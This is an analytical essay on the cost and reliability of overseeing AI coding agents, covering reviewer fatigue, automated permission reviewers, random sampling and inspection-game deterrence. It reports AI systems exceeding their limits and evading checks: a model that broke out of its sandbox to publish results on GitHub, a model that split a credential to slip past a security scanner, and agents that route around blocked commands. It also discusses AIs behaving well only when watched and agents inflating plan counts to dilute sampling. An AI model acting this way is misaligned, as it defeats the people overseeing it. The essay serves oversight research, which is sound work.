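If people get worse at reviewing with every request, sending them fewer may be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. He took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labeled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. A set of rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

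The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches a floor of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and reaches the floor at the 65th. Turan tried different thresholds and looked for the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

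| Capacity *C* | Share of actions escalated at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More review can make things worse because each review makes the reviewer less reliable on everything that comes later. Even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while an action that skips review has no chance of being caught. But past a certain point, one more review causes more misses later than it prevents. Turan found that the best escalation rate was still high, at 80 of the 125 actions when *C* is 25, because the risk scores were too poor to separate the dangerous actions from the safe ones.

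Turan acknowledges that he assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. The result follows from that assumption. A reviewer who never got tired would do best by reviewing everything, and one who recovered after a break could handle more than the model allows. The simulation shows that the best level of escalation can be below 100%, but it is not evidence that the level is 64% for any real team.

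Two of Turan's other assumptions look wrong for a working developer. Two thirds of the actions his reviewer sees are dangerous, so the reviewer never faces the low-prevalence effect. The reviewer also starts out catching every dangerous action, while Anthropic's testers started out catching about 17%. If real reviewers are like the testers, they will miss most dangerous actions however few requests they receive, and cutting the number of requests will fix only a small part of the problem.

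### What a truthful reporter would change

Reviewers miss problems partly because they can't tell that a plan is bad and partly because they aren't looking closely. Truthful reports about the plan help a great deal with the first cause.

The threat that players missed most often in the browser game was the command "npm run analyze", which they approved about two thirds of the time. It looks like a routine request to run a project's own script. In the game, the script also sent data to an outside server, and the log above the prompt contained the code that did it. A reviewer with a truthful reporter could ask whether the command will send anything outside the company and be told yes. Reviewers could also catch the silent defects in the Python tasks more easily by asking whether the code breaks any of the requirements, provided that the predictor had worked this out.

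The reporter helps a reviewer much less if they aren't paying attention. In the earlier example, a company has 32 reviewers on duty for 100 agents that produce 3,000 plans an hour. Each reviewer questions about 750 plans in an eight-hour shift and reads about 2,250 answers, nearly all of them reassuring. If one plan in 10,000 is unacceptable, each reviewer will see one about once every 13 shifts.

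The whole company produces about seven such plans a day. If reviewers miss 30% of them, as people did in Wolfe's experiment at 1% prevalence, about two a day get through. If reviewers do as badly as Anthropic's testers, about six do.

These could be overestimates, because a plain "no" is much easier to spot than a gun in a cluttered suitcase. Reviewers would also learn that a bad answer from a truthful reporter is never a false alarm about the facts, which should make them take it seriously. But the low-prevalence effect shows up even in very easy searches, such as looking for a horizontal line among vertical ones.

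Planting targets might work better here than it does for raw commands. Nobody knows what the next dangerous command will look like, so it is hard to plant a good imitation. But when the reviewer asks the same question about every plan, the bad answer always looks much the same. A company could occasionally plant a false "no, the diamond will be gone", see who approves the plan anyway, and tell them afterwards. It would have to keep the planted answers separate from the reporter's real ones, or reviewers might stop believing either.

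Nobody has measured how well people review requests when they have truthful answers in front of them, but testing this wouldn't require a working reporter. Experimenters who plant a dangerous command already know what it would do, so they could repeat Anthropic's study with a short, true statement of the consequences beside each command and count how many testers still approve.

Over time, reviewers may lose the knowledge they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight depends on. A reviewer who only reads answers may eventually know too little about the work to think of a good follow-up question.

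Human judgement is most useful for follow-up questions. For a standing question, somebody has already decided which answers are unacceptable, so the reviewer only has to check each answer against that decision. A simple program could do the same check, and it wouldn't get bored as a person might after reading "yes, it's still there" two thousand times in a shift.

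## Letting machines ask the routine questions and act on the answers

Somebody has to write each standing question and decide which answers are unacceptable, but only once. Software can then put the questions to the reporter about every plan. It lets the plan go ahead if all the answers are acceptable and blocks it if any is unacceptable. People see only the plans with unclear answers.

In the running example, 100 agents propose 3,000 plans an hour, and reviewers who ask three questions about each need 25 hours to get through them. If software asks the questions instead and escalates 1% of the plans to a person, who spends five minutes on each, the 30 escalated plans take two and a half hours to review. Total review time falls by 90%, even though each escalated plan gets ten times as much attention as before. Review time still grows with the number of plans, so if the agents speed up tenfold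 and the software keeps escalating 1%, it rises back to 25 hours.

### What twenty questions cost

Answering should take little extra compute, because the reporter reuses the predictor's computation and only has to put the result into words. If each answer takes 1% of the compute used for planning, 20 questions add 20%. A separate model that had to make its own forecast, using as much compute as the planning, would add 100% before it answered any questions.

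The reporter can answer all 20 questions at the same time, so asking all 20 delays the plan about as long as asking one. Stopping at the first bad answer saves little compute, because most plans get no bad answers.

Automation also makes it practical to question every candidate plan during the search, which people couldn't do by hand. Suppose the system forecasts the results of 1,000 candidates for every plan it proposes, and each answer takes 1% of the compute for one forecast. Asking 20 questions about every candidate adds 20% to the compute used for forecasting, while asking them only about the chosen plan adds 0.02%. A known weakness is that a search guided by fixed questions will favor any plan that gets good answers, including a bad plan whose flaws the questions don't cover.

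Reviewing the harmless plans that the software stops may cost more than the compute. If each of 20 questions stops 0.5% of harmless plans, roughly independently of the others, together they stop 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, which is around 286 plans an hour. If a person spends five minutes on each, the company needs nearly 24 reviewer-hours per hour, about as many as when people asked three questions by hand.

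If the reporter is truthful, these stops come from badly written questions rather than wrong answers. For example, the truthful answer to "Will this plan delete any files?" is yes whenever an agent clears out its own temporary files. It would be better to ask whether anyone will lose files they still need, but that is harder to answer, so more plans will be referred to a person.

Some answers will be probabilities, since a truthful reporter can't be more certain than the predictor. A company might approve plans with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the diamond, block those with more than 1 in 100, and escalate anything in between. With these limits, a company that ran 3,000 plans an hour, each with a risk of just under 1 in 10,000, would lose about seven diamonds a day. The more plans a company runs, the lower it has to set the limit for approving them.

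### Questions that nobody wrote

A plan can get good answers to 20 questions and still do harm that none of the questions covers. Suppose a company asks whether any data will leave its network, whether any customer will lose access and whether the plan will exceed its budget. All three answers could be no for a plan in which an agent finishes a job by giving a contractor permanent control of the payroll system. The predictor may represent this outcome internally, and the reporter would disclose it if anyone asked.

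A reviewer with time for follow-up questions might have found it. Software that works through a list can't find it unless the list includes a broader question, such as whether things look normal for the normal reasons. But a good plan may also be unusual, especially if the company bought a powerful AI to get ideas its staff wouldn't have had. A broad question is therefore likely to produce many unclear answers, and each takes up a person's time.

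The company can add a question after each incident, which raises the compute bill by another percentage point. This works well enough for mistakes that people can fix afterwards, but the first plan containing each new kind of mistake still gets through.

### Training a model to predict people's judgements

Some decisions are hard to turn into a list of unacceptable answers. For example, whether a redesigned website is what the customer wanted depends on many small things. In such cases, people can judge a sample of plans with the reporter's help, and the developer can train a model to predict what they would say about the rest. The time people spend then depends on how many labels they provide, however many plans the model judges. The SmartVault's evaluator works this way, although in the simplest version the people who train it see only the footage.

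*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration of the savings. The researchers trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the one they preferred. A model called a reward predictor learned to assign a number to each moment of behavior, so that the preferred clip tended to have the higher total. The agents then practiced with these numbers as their reward, and nobody watched most of that practice.

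If the two clips have predicted totals *A* and *B*, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the predictor to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, assuming they choose at random 10% of the time.

The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, so an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano, Leike and colleagues estimated that learning a separate reward model cut the number of interactions needing human feedback by a factor of about a thousand. For an Atari game, they put the labor at about $36 at the US minimum wage and the compute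 at about $25, so asking for fewer labels offered little further gain.

The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. Results on Atari were more mixed, and the method failed completely on one game, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without having to write down what a good backflip is, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

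Collecting all the labels at the start worked badly. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't show, and the reward predictor may be wrong about them. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same rally endlessly.

The researchers therefore went on asking, but less and less often. Each time an agent's total training time doubled, they asked about half as many questions per step. If the rate falls as *k*/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far, the labels needed between step *T* and step 2*T* come to *k* ln 2, so every doubling needs the same number of labels. Running an agent a thousand times as long takes about ten doublings, so the total rises by ten equal amounts instead of a thousandfold. That would make plan review much cheaper over long runs, but the rules of Pong never change,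 and a company whose agents keep getting new tools and new customers may not be able to let the rate fall.

### The labor needed when bad examples are rare

An agent that learns by trial and error can do damage before it learns what to avoid. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent this and then hand the job to a machine. Two of the researchers watched agents play three Atari games, which were slowed down so that the researchers could keep up. They blocked every action that would have led to an outcome they had declared catastrophic. After about four and a half hours, they trained a model called the Blocker on their decisions, and it took over with the games running at normal speed.

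The forbidden outcome was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level, deaths fell from 5,000 to about 100 per million frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker seemed to work until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and the Blocker had stopped the usual way of doing this. Eventually the agent went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed because that position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their labels and retrained the Blocker,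 which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The Blocker also has to stay on. When Saunders and colleagues penalized agents for catastrophes without blocking the actions that led to them, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the main reason seems to be that an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone gradually forgot that entering it was penalized, and had to enter it again to relearn this. A learned evaluator used only in training would not prevent this kind of relapse if the agent keeps learning after release.

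The four hours or so of human work in Pong come from a simple formula:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The person looks at harmless moments as well as dangerous ones, so oversight takes longer when catastrophes are rarer. The Pong agent was a beginner and blundered often. Saunders and colleagues calculated that with an agent that already mostly avoided the zone, teaching the Blocker the same simple rule would take 110 days of oversight without a break. They thought Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, would take at least a year because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges.

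The first two rows below use their figures. The others apply the formula to a company whose reviewers spend 30 seconds on each plan.

| Case | Seconds each | Observations per bad one | Bad ones needed | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, beginner agent | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that mostly avoids the zone | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 2,700 hours |
| Company plans, picked at random | 30 | 10,000 | 120 | 10,000 hours |
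| Company plans, picked so that one in ten is bad | 30 | 10 | 120 | 10 hours |

So the price per label can be misleading. If one plan in 10,000 is unacceptable, reviewers have to label 10,000 plans to find each bad example, and the 10,000 hours in the table would keep five people busy for about a year. A truthful reporter could help a great deal by picking out plans with worrying answers for people to judge, as in the last row. But the evaluator would then learn mostly about dangers that somebody had already thought to ask about. And 120 examples were enough in Pong because the rule was simple, while unacceptable company plans would be far more varied.

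Saunders and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, calling the person back only when the agent reaches somewhere unfamiliar. They pointed out that whatever decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which seems about as hard as the original problem.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) surveys systems in which a person takes over from a robot during training, and finds that the operator generally still has to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its own system gives those jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

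For office work and programming, developers can now give a general language model written rules instead of thousands of labels, which they couldn't do in 2017. This works because the model's training already covers roughly what deleting a database means.

### Auto mode

The automated reviewer in Claude Code, called auto mode, works from written rules, including more than twenty that Anthropic provides by default. The default rules cover actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass other people's checks. The rules are close to standing questions, except that a model has to infer the answers from the agent's commands. Users can add rules and list the systems they trust.

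Anthropic's announcement describes the reviewer as checking each tool call (a request by the agent to run a command, change a file or use a service). But Anthropic's earlier account of the design includes exceptions for read-only tools and for edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo. Most actions fall into these groups.

The rest get a quick check, in which a model answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning at length. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick check flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the second review reduced the share blocked to 0.4%. The same two-step design would suit standing questions.

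The second look also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A truthful reporter might not help much with this kind of mistake, because the reviewer had already identified what the command would do.

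A truthful reporter could help more with facts that the reviewer doesn't have. Auto mode deliberately withholds the results of earlier commands, as well as the agent's own explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Anthropic later began to tell the reviewer, before a command that could discard unsaved work, whether there is any. A truthful reporter could answer similar questions about any command, and the reviewer could believe the answers.

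When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the session returns to manual approval. If auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and the blocks were independent, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Three in a row would almost never happen under that assumption, but could easily happen in practice because an agent that still needs the same result may try something similar.

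Auto mode does much worse on unfamiliar work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. It let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the reviewer because they were edits to project files. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file instead. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

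The tasks were deliberately difficult, and Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. The test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. But it shows that a low error rate on ordinary work can be a poor guide to the error rate on ambiguous work, and that a harmless-looking exemption can let through more than a third of the actions that matter.

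### Results from real use

The best evidence on harm in real projects is still the comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Anthropic's grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more for severity, roughly the level of deleting rows from a working customer database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

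Users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 30 seriously harmful sessions in each. If the safety systems flagged 476 manual sessions and 1,250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but we would need to know the share of sessions flagged in each mode to rule it out. The grading model could also have made mistakes, particularly about what a user had asked for.

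The comparison makes it hard to argue that replacing ordinary manual approval caused a disaster, though that argument may be easier to make about careful manual approval. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said that people who check every action might be worse off with it, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It has nevertheless extended the default beyond the subscribers who got it in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

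Speed is part of the reason for letting machines ask the routine questions. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though heavy users may have adopted it sooner, so some of the difference could predate it. The reviewer uses so few tokens that Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, and has published figures that show how much human time it saves. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can act without asking, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that, of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer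 way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

At ten seconds each, approving 720 requests by hand takes two hours. Approving three takes half a minute, or 15 minutes if each needs five minutes of thought. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than it should. Like auto mode, it hands control back after repeated refusals, three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users to change what the sandbox allows instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Reducing requests this way saves work but lets more actions run without any check.

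### When a warning is worth raising

OpenAI also uses an automated reviewer that reads finished code and comments on mistakes before the code becomes part of a larger program. Its designers had to choose between precision, the share of its comments that are right, and recall, the share of real problems it comments on. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they put precision first. Developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. They wanted comments with a high value for

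P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 70% chance of being right saves 42 − 10 − 3 = 29 minutes on average. At 20%, the average is 12 − 10 − 8 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment.

The answer changes when the mistake could be serious. A comment that might prevent a failure requiring 100 hours of repair is worth about 40 minutes, even with a 1% chance of being right. Putting precision first is therefore sensible for comments on everyday code, but not for the last check before an irreversible action.

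Checking can also take far longer than ten minutes. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment on her code and learning only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. If checking takes an hour, even the comment with a 70% chance of being right takes more time than it saves. A truthful reporter would be very valuable here because the developer could ask it whether the code will fail in the way the comment describes.

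By October 2025, the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It found a large share of the serious problems in a test set while using a small fraction of the tokens that the coding agent had used to write the code, and a bigger token budget mostly reduced false alarms. Finding one fault in a piece of code usually takes less searching than writing the code correctly. But the test contained only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't measure how many problems both reviewers missed.

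### Reviewers with the same blind spots

OpenAI's reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code. If the agent leaves 100 faults in the code and a reviewer independently misses 10% of them, ten remain. But those 100 faults are there because the model missed them, and it may well miss many of them again. Trębacz and colleagues found that when they cut the reviewer's budget, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. This could be because of a shared blind spot, or because the remaining faults in model-written code are harder to find.

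They watch for the problem by comparing how often comments lead to changes. This happens with 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% on code written by people, which they take as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. This is weak reassurance because a fault the reviewer misses produces no comment, so the comparison leaves it out. Trębacz also noticed people starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe, which makes them less likely to find such faults themselves.

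A truthful reporter is even closer to the system it reports on, because it uses the predictor's own computation. Suppose an agent plans to delete an old hospital database, and the predictor has no information that the database holds the only copy of some patients' records. If someone asks whether anyone will lose records they need, the reporter truthfully gives the predictor's forecast that no one will. The agent can't be hiding the loss on purpose, since it lacks that information too, but the records are still lost.

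Asking more questions won't help with this, and neither will adding more reporters. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would train several different reporting heads and treat an action as a problem if any of them reported tampering. That protects against one dishonest reporter, but all of them draw on the same predictor. A second predictor, trained on different data, might have information about the records. But it would have to make its own forecast, so if it were as large as the first, it would add about 100% to the cost of forecasting, compared with 20% for the standing questions. The hospital's staff may also know about the records, but the software has approved the plan without showing it to them.

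## Questioning only a random sample

A company could ask people, such as the hospital's staff, to look at some of the plans its software has approved. If it picks the plans at random, nobody has to guess which ones have problems.

The company could sample randomly in two ways. It could question 1% of the AI's plans thoroughly and let the rest go ahead, which saves reviewers' time. Or it could ask about every plan but pick only a few questions at random each time from a long list, which mainly saves compute.

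### Questioning 1% of the plans

The 100 agents in the running example propose 3,000 plans an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Questioning a random 1% of the plans instead of all of them cuts the reviewer time needed for each hour of plans from 25 hours to 15 minutes.

To work out what the company learns from this, suppose that a share *p* of all plans is bad and that reviewers recognize every bad plan they question. A plan picked at random is good with probability 1 − *p*. If the picks are independent, *n* of them are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

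P(at least one bad plan among *n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing a bad plan, *n* has to be about 3/*p*:

| Share of plans that are bad | Reviews needed | Reviewer time | Time to collect them with a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours | 4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 25,000 hours | 11 years |

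The table also shows what a company can conclude when its reviews find no bad plans. If at least 1 plan in 10,000 were bad, 30,000 reviews would find one at least 95% of the time. So a company with 30,000 clean reviews can be 95% sure that fewer than 1 plan in 10,000 is bad. But its agents carried out 3 million plans in those six weeks, so almost 300 of them could still have been bad. The company also has to restart the count whenever it changes the model or gives the agents a new kind of work.

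A clean record is weaker evidence when reviewing is careless. If reviewers notice only a share *d* of the bad plans they question, *p* in the formula becomes *dp*. Reviewers who notice 70% of those plans need about 43,000 clean reviews to reach the same conclusion, and reviewers who do as badly as Anthropic's testers need 220,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for auditors of companies that handle personal data. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. The book recommends improving detection or choosing better which controls to inspect, rather than hiring more auditors. But in the formula, doubling the number of inspections helps as much as doubling the detection rate, so the advice depends on automated checks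 being cheaper than people. A system that reports truthfully would presumably improve detection too.

Sampling is much worse at stopping bad plans than at counting them. Reviewing a 1% sample stops only 1% of the bad plans. If 1 plan in 10,000 is bad, the agents propose about seven bad plans a day, but reviewers see one roughly every two weeks.

On average, 99 bad plans go ahead for each one that reviewers stop. If bad plans are rarer, the ratio is the same, but it takes longer for that many to occur. A company might tolerate 99 badly worded emails if it can then fix the cause, but it would not tolerate 99 deleted databases.

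A company can learn more from a small sample if reviewers record the probability of a bad answer instead of just "good" or "bad". Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied requests for dangerous information, such as how to make chlorine gas. For each request, they estimated the probability of a harmful reply, even if the model nearly always refused. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as more requests are added, so they fitted a straight line to the ten highest, on logarithmic scales, and extended it to larger sets. In 86% of their misuse tests, the forecast based on 900 requests was within a factor of ten of the actual risk for 90,000.

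A reviewer could similarly ask a truthful reporter for the chance that each sampled plan will lose the diamond. This could be useful before a release, when the company has few plans to study but expects a hundred times as many after it. But the forecast assumes that later plans will resemble the sampled ones, and a tenfold error is the difference between one lost diamond a decade and one a year.

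### Asking 5 questions out of 100

Suppose a company has 100 standing questions and its software asks a random five of them about each plan. If each answer takes 1% of the compute used for planning, sampling cuts the extra compute from 100% to 5% of that amount. Sampling doesn't help much if people ask the questions. Five answers take 50 seconds, so 3,000 plans need about 42 reviewer-hours, more than when reviewers asked three fixed questions.

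If a plan would fail exactly one of the 100 questions, the software has a 5% chance of asking that question. If many plans have the same fault, the chance that the software misses it in all of the first *n* is 0.95ⁿ, so it takes about 45 faulty plans to have a 90% chance of catching the fault at least once. On average, 19 faulty plans go ahead before the software catches one.

A random sample is more likely to expose a plan with many faults. If a plan would fail 10 of the questions, the sample includes at least one of them about 42% of the time, rising to 68% if it would fail 20.

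Asking all 100 questions about 5% of the plans would use the same number of answers. It would stop only 5% of the bad plans, however many questions they failed, so spreading the questions across all the plans is at least as good for stopping them. But questioning a few plans thoroughly lets reviewers see which faults occur together and ask follow-up questions.

If the questioner asked the same five questions every time, a search that had to satisfy only those five could settle on plans that fail the other 95, though this approach would also take little compute and would catch every plan that failed one of the five. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends some random audits for a similar reason, since agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

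The software should draw the questions after the plan is final, and an agent shouldn't get a new draw by resubmitting the same plan. Otherwise, a plan whose only fault was caught in the first draw has a 95% chance of passing the second.

### When mistakes are cheap enough to learn from

Letting 99 bad plans through may be acceptable if the company uses the hundredth to improve the system. Christiano gave the general argument in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

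In a low-stakes setting, developers can train the system on the decisions that come up, without anticipating every difficult one. When the system's work changes, it may do badly for a while, but people judge the new decisions too, and retraining corrects the problem. These periods do little harm in total because no small group of decisions matters much.

Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with them, and *T* the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss should be at most a constant times

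ρ × *k* × √*T*

Suppose the constant is 1, a decision can cost at most $100, and training runs 100 decisions behind. Over a million decisions, the maximum loss is $10 million, or $10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the maximum loss rises to $100 million but falls to $1 per decision. If a single decision could cost $10 billion, the limit would be too high to be useful.

Researchers can prove limits of this kind for simple models whose loss function is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the best overall, but not for neural networks. Christiano expected similar limits to hold for neural networks because a failure to find the best network in training would hurt the aligned system in the comparison as well as the unaligned one. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with his view.

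He doesn't say what share of the decisions people have to judge. A random sample should be enough in principle, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but the system will learn more slowly. If the average loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judged decisions, judging only 1% of them makes the loss ten times as large.

### How well the assumptions hold

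In Christiano's formula, *k* is a number of decisions, not days. If the company in the example retrains its agents once a week, they carry out 504,000 plans between retrainings. At a rate of 1 bad plan in 10,000, about 50 of those are bad. If the agents become ten times as fast and retraining still takes a week, about 500 are bad. A setting can therefore stop being low-stakes because the agents get faster, even if no single plan becomes more dangerous.

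A company can limit the damage by pausing the system while retraining it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, involving a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused access after staff saw the model take unwanted actions during limited internal use. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks that followed. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is a real example of the correction Christiano had in mind.

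One of those failures was impossible to undo, though. The model had developed a better method for training small language models, and OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did little harm, but publishing customers' medical records would have done much more.

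Retraining also requires judgements that are right on average. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors by human judges to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic errors. A truthful reporter should prevent many factual errors. But if reviewers regularly approve plans that give contractors too much access, retraining will teach the agents to propose more such plans.

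Harm can also build up through individually minor decisions. Christiano points out that a situation could deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces that people don't understand. OpenAI saw a small example when a security scanner blocked its model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two fragments and rejoined them later, so the scanner never checked the whole credential. If reviewers sample 1% of actions separately, two actions that look suspicious only in combination will both be in the sample only once in 10,000 times. It is better to sample whole jobs and ask the reporter what each job will lead to.

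Christiano's argument also requires that the AI can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources. This requirement rules out many of the disasters people worry about most. An AI could also undermine the retraining less visibly, by behaving well whenever it can tell that people will judge a decision.

Buhl and colleagues show how much work it might take to make these assumptions true. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Two AI systems debate every action, not just a sample, and the results go into further training. The final paper has to pass several more checks.

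The safety case has to show that the system can't make enough errors to cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose that would take five errors between resets. If the system takes 10,000 actions in each run and 1 in 10,000 is an error, it will make one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, five or more will occur in about one run in 270. With two runs a day, that is once every four or five months, so even this error rate would be far too high. The errors aren't independent if the system coordinates them, and Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error could be part of a coordinated attempt to cause such an outcome. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind.

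### How much sampling would deter a violation

The calculations so far treat bad plans as accidents that happen at a steady rate. But a system that weighs whether to break a rule might break it less often if reviewers could catch it. Game theorists have studied this problem, which they call an inspection game, since the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys their work.

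Suppose a violation is worth *g* to the violator if it succeeds and costs the violator *P* if an inspector catches it. Inspectors check a random share *r* of actions and recognize every violation they check. The violator's expected gain is

(1 − *r*) × *g* − *r* × *P*

The expected gain from a violation is zero or less when *r* is at least *g*/(*g* + *P*). If *g* is 1 and *P* is 99, a 1% sample brings the expected gain to zero. The violator then has no reason to prefer either choice, so in practice the inspector would want a slightly higher rate. If reviewers recognize only 70% of violations, the rate has to rise to about 1.4%, and if they recognize 13.6%, to about 7.4%.

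In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms-control treaties, and a similar one for ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If a fare is €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors need to check 5% of passengers for fare dodging to cost as much, on average, as buying a ticket. Avenhaus found that the figures for Munich roughly fitted his formula. But the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, when in theory they should have covered all of it. One explanation he gives is that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone's ticket. A company would have the same problem if its agents could tell which plans people were going to question.

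The inspected party might also interfere with the sampling. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered inspectors who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. He warned that a country might tamper with the population they sample from. Agents could do something similar if reviewers questioned exactly 30 plans an hour. By splitting their harmless work into enough extra plans to double the total, they would halve the chance that reviewers question any particular plan.

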